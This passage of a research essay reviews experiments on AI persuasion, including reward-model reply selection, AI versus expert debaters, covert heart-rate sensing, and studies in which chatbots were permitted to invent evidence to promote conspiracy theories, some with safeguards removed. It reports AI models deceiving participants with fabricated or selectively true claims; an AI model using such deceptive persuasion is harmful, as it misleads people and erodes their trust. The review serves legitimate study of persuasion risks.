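One result in the same study fits the strong claim better. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 persuasive conversations to train a *reward model*, a program that scores another model's output. It predicted from the conversation so far how far the person's belief would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The reward model is a causal listener model only if its predictions depend on who is listening as well as on what makes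 a good reply in general.

The reward model, which predicted people's reactions, raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped models from AI companies less, by 0.63 points on average. Training open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations didn't reliably help.

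The reward model also increased the number of claims, but only by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added to the open-weight models, so most of the gain must come from something else. The reward model may have chosen replies that suited the particular listener, or clearer and better-argued replies that would have suited anyone. Giving it a profile of the listener changed little, which slightly favors the second explanation.

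### More claims and more errors

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and they counted scores above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate.

The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with the other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared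 with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that falsehoods pile up when a model tries to produce many facts, rather than making its argument more persuasive. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

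The fabrication test is weak evidence about what a skilled liar could do. The instruction to fabricate increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions of the model were almost equally inaccurate. The test shows only that this instruction didn't help the model persuade. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs have more directly tested an AI that was allowed to lie.

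The results are still fairly encouraging for an honest advocate. If a false claim persuades about as much as a true one, an advocate that deleted the six or seven false claims from the most persuasive conversations would lose about two of its 15.9 points. It could recover some of that loss by replacing them with true claims.

### Experts against a fast writer

Human persuaders differ in how well they read people, so experts are a natural comparison for the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The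 AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt.

Compared with a control conversation about a neutral topic, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. The AI moved opinion by at least 4.6 points more than any of these groups. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones they led with facts.

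The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and by restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They also limited one version of the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The last column shows the unrestricted AI's lead over each persuader within the same experiment.

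| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Lead of the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

The limited AI and the coached debaters tied. The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 but barely changed the number of turns (6.4 instead of 6.5). The limited AI therefore had about as many chances to learn what the other person thought, but lost its whole advantage over the experts. This suggests that the advantage came from the volume of writing rather than a better understanding of people.

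The word limit may also have affected how well the listener felt understood, because a persuader can answer several of a listener's concerns in 294 words but only one in 55. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower for argument strength and for how much they had learned, and nearly 7 points lower for making them feel understood.

The number of claims can't fully explain the results, because the debaters made far fewer than the AI. Coaching raised their count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6 per conversation. The limited AI made about 12 and did no better. When the AI roughly tripled its claims, from 12 to 37, it gained 4.2 points. If claims mattered equally whoever made them, the limited AI should have led the coached debaters by about 3.5 points. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps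 because they chose better ones or fitted them to the person. In the researchers' own analysis, humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI at an equal number of claims, but chance could explain that difference.

### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that can't be distinguished with their 2026 data. Each claim may add a little, as in the calculation with 50 comparisons of outside testing. A long list may also be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener is receptive to. Or listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

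On the second explanation, volume substitutes for knowing the listener. Suppose each claim about the safety bill independently has a 5 percent chance of changing the engineer's mind. A persuader who makes $k$ claims then changes his mind with probability $1-0.95^k$, which is 21 percent for 4.6 claims, 46 percent for 12 and 85 percent for 37. A persuader with a good causal model of the listener might need only one claim. Unlike a human debater, an AI that writes 300 words in a second can do without that model.

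The third explanation is harder to reconcile with rational persuasion, since a listener impressed by the length of a list isn't examining what is on it. The study provides some evidence of this. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The epistemic vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe gave little protection here, perhaps because nobody can check 37 claims during a conversation of about 14 minutes.

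The AI's advantage shrank with time. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, whereas an impression based only on the length of a list should fade quickly.

### Experiments in which personalization helped

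Smaller experiments have found more benefit from personalization. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews two often-cited papers. In four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles worked better than non-personalized ones. When Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 demographic information about the person it was debating, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in about two thirds of the trials.

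The second result compares an AI that has a profile with a human debater, but isolating the profile's effect requires a comparison with the same AI without the profile. Salvi and colleagues also tested that version, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which lists 300 participants for each version of the AI. The meta-analysis combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalization.

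Newer experiments have tested more kinds of personal information. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed American participants six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

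In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, personalized posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The researchers suggest that personalization worked better the second time because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. But GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so this explanation can apply only to the human-written posts.

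Posts written for the wrong reader failed more consistently. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly personalized posts 4.93, and its wrongly personalized posts 4.55. An experiment that compared only correct and wrong profiles would have found a clear benefit from personalization, even though generic posts did just as well as correctly personalized ones.

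The personality experiment by Meguellati and colleagues has this problem. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone ads for people high in openness (roughly, curiosity and imagination) and for people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Open people rated the phone in the openness ad at 4.14 out of 5, and less open people rated it at 3.71. The neuroticism ad did no better with the people it was meant for, who were if anything less inclined to buy the phone. Neither comparison includes a generic ad, so even the openness result might have nothing to do with matching, because open people might like phone ads in general more than other people do.

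### A persuader that reads heart rate

A manipulator may gain more from knowing how the listener is reacting during the conversation than from a profile made beforehand. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensed but Not Told*. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against their opinions, using at most two sentences per reply. In half of the conversations, it also received information about changes in their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

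While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with sensing on. They moved toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without. On a 100-point scale, that difference would be about 9.5 points, more than twenty times the benefit of personalization in the large British study, although the uncertainty range is about 1 to 18 points.

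The experiment doesn't show that the signals caused this difference, which it would need to do to strongly support the claim that good persuaders need to read emotions. The model received the signals together with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt. Without sensing, it received neither. With sensing on, an average of 68 percent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent with sensing off, so it may have been more persuasive just because it asserted more. In the researchers' pilot test, judges noticed adaptation to emotion in almost every reply when the model had both the signals and the instructions, and in 15 percent when it had only the instructions. This shows that the combination changed the replies, but not that it made them more persuasive or that the model read the emotion correctly. A better control would give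 the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared tailored messages with different kinds of generic ones. A one-line phone ad, a 280-character post and a two-sentence reply have little room for information, so a detail that suits the reader can make a noticeable difference. In the British experiments, the generic version was a conversation full of facts. If a long list of facts usually includes one that suits the listener, knowing in advance which one is less useful.

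The kind of information matters too. The engineer typed that he objects to a fixed threshold, which would be hard to predict from his age and party. His heart rate might reveal that an argument has annoyed him, but not why.

The answer can also depend on which outcome a study measures. Wei and colleagues' participants sometimes found the chatbot's points valid but kept their opinions. Personalization raised donations in the donation study's second experiment but did not raise the ratings of GPT-4.5's posts. Giving money may depend on different things than agreeing with a policy. In the final experiment with human experts, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain what a single donation would achieve. It raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per pound of bonus money, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Participants rated the AI higher than the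 canvassers for both emotional appeal and information, so the ratings don't show which of the two made them give.

The last difference is the size of the studies. An experiment with 24 people could not detect a gain of 0.43 points. Experiments that small can detect only large effects, and when they report an effect, they tend to overestimate it even if it is real.

### Reading the listener without a profile

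The most serious objection to this evidence against personalization is that a model in conversation can learn about its listener without being given a profile. In the British study, GPT-4o moved opinion by 41 percent more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 by 52 percent more. If the engineer complains about fixed thresholds in his first message, the model already has the main thing a stated-reasons model would contain, and his wording may also hint at his job or mood. The 0.43 points would then measure the value of having a few of these facts one turn early, and would be weak evidence about the value of knowing the listener.

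The number of claims alone probably can't explain why conversations were more persuasive than messages. The advantage was 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. At 0.30 points per claim, the conversations would need about 10 to 12 more claims than the messages to produce it. The average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims in total, although these two models probably made more than that.

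A conversation holds people's attention for longer than a fixed message and lets them ask for the facts they want, much like readers who look up their own objection on a page of common questions. Its extra effect therefore needn't come from the model's understanding of the person. The 200-word message, which couldn't respond to anything the reader said, still achieved about two thirds of the conversation's effect or slightly more.

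Let $Y(k,r)$ be the average shift in opinion when a persuader makes $k$ claims, with $r=1$ if its replies depend on what the listener writes and $r=0$ if they don't. If the conversation contains $k_c$ claims and the message $k_s$, the advantage of conversation is

$$Y(k_c,1)-Y(k_s,0)=\underbrace{Y(k_c,1)-Y(k_c,0)}_{\text{responding to the listener}}+\underbrace{Y(k_c,0)-Y(k_s,0)}_{\text{more claims}}.$$

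The British study measured both terms on the left. Separating the two on the right requires $Y(k_c,0)$, the effect of a persuader that makes as many claims as in a conversation but never reacts to the listener. The experiment with the limited AI compared $Y(37,1)$ with $Y(12,1)$, so it shows that the number of claims matters when the persuader can respond, but it doesn't measure how well a persuader would do if it couldn't.

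A long article with the same number of claims would be a rough substitute, though people might skim it. A better one would be a series of messages that the AI writes in advance and sends one at a time, with the participant replying after each. Participants would spend as long and write as much as in an ordinary conversation, but the AI couldn't use their replies to tailor its messages. The messages would have to avoid seeming rude when a participant's question goes unanswered, since rudeness alone might make people resist them.

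If the responsive AI did much better, a further comparison could show what it was responding to. A second program could reduce each of the participant's messages to a list of its reasons before the persuader saw it. This would remove most clues to age, education and mood but keep the objections. If the AI persuaded just as well from the list, it would need only a stated-reasons model. If it did much worse, it must have been using something people revealed without meaning to, as the strong claim predicts.

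The same method would work for the persuasion reward model. Researchers could have it score replies to the engineer using the legislator's side of a conversation on the same topic, then check how much of the 2.32 points remained. The points that remained would come from predicting which arguments work in general, while the points lost would measure how much the model had learned to predict one particular person.

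## Experiments on conspiracy beliefs: removing the facts and permitting lies

Most of the British participants discussed policies that many of them may never have thought hard about before. Someone who has believed for twenty years that the moon landing was faked should be much harder to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, describe an influential idea that conspiracy beliefs resist counterevidence because they fulfill psychological needs. A believer might need to feel safe, or to belong to a group that sees through the official story.

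Conspiracy beliefs are therefore a good test of the claim that a persuader has to model people's emotions and weak points. If a belief serves a need, a persuader should have to find out which need it is, and reciting evidence alone should fail.

Costello and colleagues had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their own theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect persisted two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false.

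The evidence was only one possible reason for this success. The researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral, and people may defer to a machine they consider impartial. The AI was also polite, wrote at length and had several rounds to wear down objections.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 American conspiracy believers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and what had convinced them of it. An AI restated the belief in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who answered 50 or more, whose average was about 81. These participants then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 in the first experiment or GPT-5.2 in the second, and rated the sentence again.

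| Version | Experiment | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the AI argues against the theory with reasons and evidence | 1 | 10.9 points |
| The AI informs instead of persuading | 1 | 11.6 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 points |
| Participants expect a debate | 1 | 11.9 points |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 1 | 13.8 points |
| The rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 1 | 13.3 points |
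| Participants rate the belief before explaining it in detail | 1 | 10.3 points |
| The AI may not use facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 points |
| Baseline | 2 | 14.6 points |
| The AI sends one tailored message | 2 | 11.8 points |
| The AI talks about an unrelated topic | 2 | 1.4 points |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect, which shrank by about two thirds. Some of the remaining 3.8-point drop in belief may have nothing to do with what the AI wrote, since belief also fell slightly in the second experiment when people talked about firefighters or pets.

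The other versions could still differ from the baseline by a few points, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. The results show that hiding the aim wasn't what made the conversations work, though an AI might still be somewhat less persuasive when it announces its aim.

The ban covered counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, but the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It used analogies and sympathy instead. When one participant wrote that the government and drug companies were hiding a cure for cancer, the AI talked about dedicated doctors and nurses, and the participant's confidence stayed at 100. In 91 percent of its first messages, the AI acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked the believer to think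 of the people affected by the events. About 24 percent of the participants who explained their reaction found it off topic or superficial, compared with 4 percent in the other versions.

This is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of emotional manipulation than it may seem. The researchers kept the AI from using facts, but they didn't ask it to work out what each believer got from the theory. Its appeals to sympathy would have suited almost anyone. A skilled manipulator might have found that one participant felt powerless and another enjoyed being in the know, and tailored the message to each. The experiment shows that evidence accounts for most of what this AI achieved, but not how much someone good at reading emotions could achieve without evidence.

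In the short version, the AI wrote about half as many words as in the baseline (588 instead of 1,226) and made a third fewer claims (18 instead of 26), yet belief fell at least as far. This is surprising after the British results, in which more claims went with more persuasion. Across the two experiments, belief didn't fall further in conversations with more specific factual claims, but it did when a larger share of the claims were about what would follow if the theory were true, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over fifty years. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that a long list of claims makes up for not knowing which one the listener needs. An AI that has read why someone believes a theory can answer that reason directly.

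Another model judged only 70 percent of the theories people named in the first experiment to be false or mostly false. Among those, belief fell by 13.4 points in the baseline and 2.9 without facts, so the facts made a bigger difference for these theories, as they should. But the baseline instructions told the AI to argue against the theory whether or not it was true. The informing version, in which the AI had to explain which claims were true or false, is closer to what an honest advocate would do, and it did about as well as the baseline.

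The effect also didn't depend on participants regarding the AI as a special authority. It was larger among people who trusted AI more, but those with low trust still moved about 11 points further than people who discussed something else. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded that the chatbots worked even though people perceived them as AI.

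Beliefs with strong social roots also weakened. In the quarter of participants whose friends and family shared the theory most widely, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report success even with theories that have been central to anti-Jewish prejudice for centuries.

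### What the AI knew about each believer

The AI in *Just the Facts* received the restated belief, the participant's rating and the participant's own account of why they believed it. The researchers had also asked about age, gender, religion and party, but they didn't give the AI those answers. The AI therefore had something close to a stated-reasons model, which was enough to shift beliefs that supposedly served unstated needs.

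The main objection to the British evidence against personalization was that a model can learn more about its listener as they talk. The single message largely removes that possibility, because the AI wrote it before seeing any reaction and so couldn't test a guess about the person and adjust. It had about 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with an uncertainty range of 58 to 101 percent. The AI could still have inferred something about a person's mood or education from what they had written, such as a paragraph on why they believed Princess Diana was murdered.

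The AI saw the participant's reasons in every version, so *Just the Facts* doesn't test a generic message. Even when the rated sentence left out the participant's evidence, the AI read that evidence and could answer it.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a generic message. It reports two experiments with people who held a conspiratorial belief about a recent event. The first included 472 people in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and the second included 1,042 in the days after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants either discussed their belief with an AI, read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, or debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

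| Comparison | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the belief, compared with the chat about pets | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Conversation about the belief, compared with the fact list | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Fact list, compared with the chat about pets (by subtraction) | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |

The list had less than a fifth of the conversation's effect. This is a problem for the view that a rough picture of the audience is enough, since the list was accurate, had sources and was the same for everyone. But it was far from the best possible generic message. It described what had happened and left readers to work out how that bore on their theory. A page that argued against the ten most common theories, like the AI advocate's page of answers to objections, would be a fairer comparison. The conversation also differed from the list in length and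 in letting people reply, although the result for the single message suggests that replying doesn't account for most of the effect.

These experiments also show what an AI does when it has few facts to report. Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. The share of the AI's sentences that used facts and reasoning was about 10 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. The AI relied more on asking questions, advising people to look for credible sources, and saying it was too early to be sure. Saying it is too early to be sure is still rational persuasion, because it gives the listener a reason to doubt a detailed story about a plot, and the listener can examine that reason.

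The psychologist Robbie Sutton doubts that such results refute the theory of psychological needs. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry. Most participants in the 2024 study still believed their theory afterwards, as did most in *Just the Facts*, where 23 percent of those who started above the midpoint in the second baseline ended below it.

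Limited evidence suggests that people who lose confidence in one theory don't turn to another, as they might if the underlying need remained. In the 2024 study, belief in other popular theories fell by about 2.5 points. A month after the conversations about Kirk, belief in other theories was 3.3 points lower than in the comparison groups, but the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero once Costello and colleagues adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up. Needs may well explain why people take up these theories, but a persuader can apparently weaken the belief without addressing the need.

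### Giving the AI permission to lie

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether arguing from evidence works as well for false conclusions as for accurate ones. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of these theories false. An AI read each person's description and argued either for or against the theory. Its instructions were otherwise the same for both sides, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

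| AI and instructions | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, may invent evidence | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, may invent evidence | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
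| Gemini 3 Pro, may invent evidence | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4, may invent evidence | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it, and chance could explain the small differences in the first two rows. Removing its safeguards made little difference because the ordinary version already tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations. The participants were undecided, so the results don't show that an AI could persuade a firm skeptic that the moon landing was faked.

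Listeners did little to protect themselves from false claims. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative, with stronger arguments and no more bias, than the AI that argued against it. When all four experiments were pooled, the AI that argued against the theory had the better ratings, so the ratings are mixed evidence. The change in belief is clearer evidence. In the first experiment, over a quarter of the AI's claims were false when it promoted the theory, compared with 12 percent when it argued against it. If people had been able to spot invented evidence during the conversation, the AI that promoted the theory should have been much less persuasive than it was.

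The accurate side did have one advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Suppose a listener knows that an AI is equally likely to have argued for or against a false theory, and finds that she has moved by at least 40 points. The probability that it argued against the theory is then

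$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.07}\approx 0.70.$$

In Scott Alexander's terms, the AI's arguments were a nearly symmetric weapon on average and a mildly asymmetric one for dramatic changes of mind. Even some of this asymmetry may come from the scale, because the average participant started at 55 and had more room to fall than to rise.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the conversations, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had probably misled them. A second AI, which had the full transcript, then rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior, rose to 99 percent after the conversation and dropped to 10 percent after the correction. Few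 people deceived outside an experiment will get a correction within minutes from a program that has a full record of what they were told.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. With the three models that usually promoted the theory as instructed, the proportion rose by 4 to 9 points after they heard the case for it, though each increase could be due to chance. Because a false post can damage the reputation of the person who shares it, this caution fits the view of Sperber and colleagues that people check claims more closely when it matters to them whether the claims are true.

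### What a truth constraint changes

In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, but the effect of arguing for them fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. The share of false claims among those supporting a theory fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent. Costello and colleagues call this experiment exploratory because they didn't register it separately in advance, and they compare the results with earlier samples.

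The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations, the AI didn't try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If $x$ is the average rise in the rest, then

$$0.85\,x-0.15\times 14.4\approx 4.6,$$

which gives $x\approx 8$. Of the roughly 7 points that the constraint removed, about 4 therefore came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the AI didn't do what it was told.

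An AI that tried to mislead people but stayed close to the truth still raised belief by about 8 points. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the claims it made for a theory were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Such an AI can mislead by omission. When arguing for chemtrails, for example, it could truthfully say that governments have paid for cloud seeding but leave out how ordinary vapor trails form.

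GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had such a constraint, although its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favor. Only 3.6 percent of GPT-5.2's claims in favor of the theories were false, compared with 41 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 82 percent for Grok 4 and 89 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude raised belief the most, although its share of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini. This fits the British finding that falsehoods probably weren't what made the most persuasive settings persuasive, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

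A model can also be wrong when it is arguing for the accurate side. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. Any rule requiring an AI to use only accurate claims depends on the AI's information, which is weakest about recent events.

### How the results bear on the main views

The AI had the same information whether it was promoting a theory or arguing against it. It read a short description of what the person thought and why, then supplied claims that seemed to bear on those reasons. The strong claim is right insofar as a persuader and a deceiver can use the same model of the listener, but the model here was shallow. Most chatbots can read a paragraph and respond to it, so success at this kind of persuasion is little evidence that a system understands people's fears and weak points or could outwit its overseers.

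That is only partly good news, because if deception doesn't require a deep model of the person being deceived, developers can't prevent it by keeping that model shallow. GPT-4o persuaded people of false theories without having their personal profiles, so withholding profiles would not have stopped it.

The results are just as much a problem for the view that evidence and argument need only a rough picture of the audience. Its supporters are right that evidence accounts for most of the persuasion. But they also assumed that a deceiver needs to know more about the listener than an honest persuader does, and in a conversation of five or ten minutes, the AI apparently didn't need to know more to deceive. Claims that looked like evidence persuaded about as well as real evidence, and accuracy had a clear advantage on average only when the AI's instructions or training favored it. The fact list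 also did much worse than a conversation that answered each person's own reasons.

Defenders of rough models can reply that a deceiver faces difficulties later, when the listener checks a claim or repeats it to somebody else. The corrections and the social media posts support this reply.

These experiments best fit the view that persuasion and deception draw on the same knowledge of the listener but use it differently. The researchers changed how the AI used that knowledge by changing a few sentences in its instructions. But anyone who controls the instructions can change them back, and GPT-5.2's resistance depended on choices its developer had made earlier. The deceptions were also brief. To keep someone who asks questions and has well-informed colleagues believing something false for months, a deceiver would probably need to know much more than the reasons that person typed into a survey.

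## Mass audiences and small groups of officials

An AI advocate for the safety bill could address a million voters or only the few legislators who will decide on it. Small effects add up across many voters, while changing one legislator's mind may be enough to decide the vote. Knowing its listeners may therefore help the advocate more with one audience than with the other.

### What tailoring is worth

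As with the messages for Democrats and Republicans, the value of tailoring, $V$, is the average effect when each person gets the message that moves them most, minus the average effect of the best single message. Suppose half of the audience are parents and half are engineers. Message A, which describes an accident with a chatbot, moves parents by 4 points and engineers by 3. Message B, which explains how outside testers work, moves parents by 2 points and engineers by 4. The best single message is A, which averages 3.5 points. If the advocate sends A to the parents and B to the engineers, the average rises to 4 points, so $V=0.5$.

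The advocate will sometimes mistake a parent for an engineer or the reverse. If it misclassifies a share $e$ of each group, parents move by $4-2e$ points on average and engineers by $4-e$, so the overall average with tailoring is $4-1.5e$. With 30 percent misclassified, this is 3.55, hardly better than sending everyone A. When a third are misclassified, tailoring does no better than sending everyone A, and beyond that it does worse. An advocate that knows how unreliable its guesses are can avoid this loss by sending B only to people it is more than two-thirds sure are engineers.

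The number of listeners doesn't affect $V$. If a point means one more supporter per hundred people, message A wins 35,000 supporters in an audience of a million, and perfect tailoring wins 5,000 more. A larger audience makes those 5,000 worth pursuing, but it also makes a better version of message A worth more. Building profiles usually takes more work as the audience grows, while the advocate has to find a good general message only once.

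### Measured returns to political targeting

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured the value of tailoring in a 2023 study. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed more than 23,000 participants either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads. The two policies were a universal basic income and the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. The researchers then trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best on whom. In a second phase, with over 5,000 participants, they compared the model's choices with the best single ad from the first phase and with ads picked at random.

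Targeting by one attribute, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. The researchers measured this on new participants, so the gain can't be due only to picking ads that did well by chance in the first phase. In an audience of two equal groups, a gain that size would arise if each ad moved its target group by 4 points and the other group by about 0.7. Coppock usually found smaller differences between groups, but he studied facts and arguments, while a political ad may also show which side it comes from.

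Adding more attributes, up to four, brought no further gain, possibly because finer targeting requires more data. If 20,000 people are split evenly among 20 ads, each ad has 1,000 viewers. Splitting those viewers by one yes-or-no attribute leaves about 500 per group, and splitting them by four leaves about 62. A statistical model can use data from one group to help estimate responses in another, but its estimates of which ads work on whom still become less reliable. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that companies selling products can see who buys and keep improving their targeting, while campaigns rarely learn how people voted. An AI that reads thousands of replies might have less trouble learning what works.

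A study outside politics suggests that more data about people can help in tailoring messages to them. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimates how messages affect the energy use of the light bulbs people choose. When a model tailors messages using twenty characteristics, the estimated average energy intensity is 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best uniform message. With ten characteristics, the figures are 1.86 and 1.87. The gain was small, and most of it came from the additional ten characteristics.

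The political result also depended on the issue. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarized the study, reports that targeting was over twice as persuasive as the best single ad on immigration. In a further experiment, the researchers could choose different issues for different people, but they found no evidence that targeting beat a single well-tested ad. Two studies of AI-written messages, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for targeting over a generic message.

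*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* argues that small advantages still matter at scale. It simulates 100,000 people and estimates that matching an ad to their personality would persuade 2,490 more of them than an ordinary mismatch would. But the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the ad above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, even if their opinion hasn't changed. Like the phone-ad experiment, it doesn't include a generic ad for comparison.

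### When a broad message wins

In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested much finer targeting in Britain. They built messages from interchangeable parts, such as a hopeful or gloomy opening, a mention of jobs or security, and policies for energy, homes and transport. A representative sample of participants compared pairs of messages. The researchers then combined the most popular parts into one broad message and trained a model to assemble a separate message for each individual.

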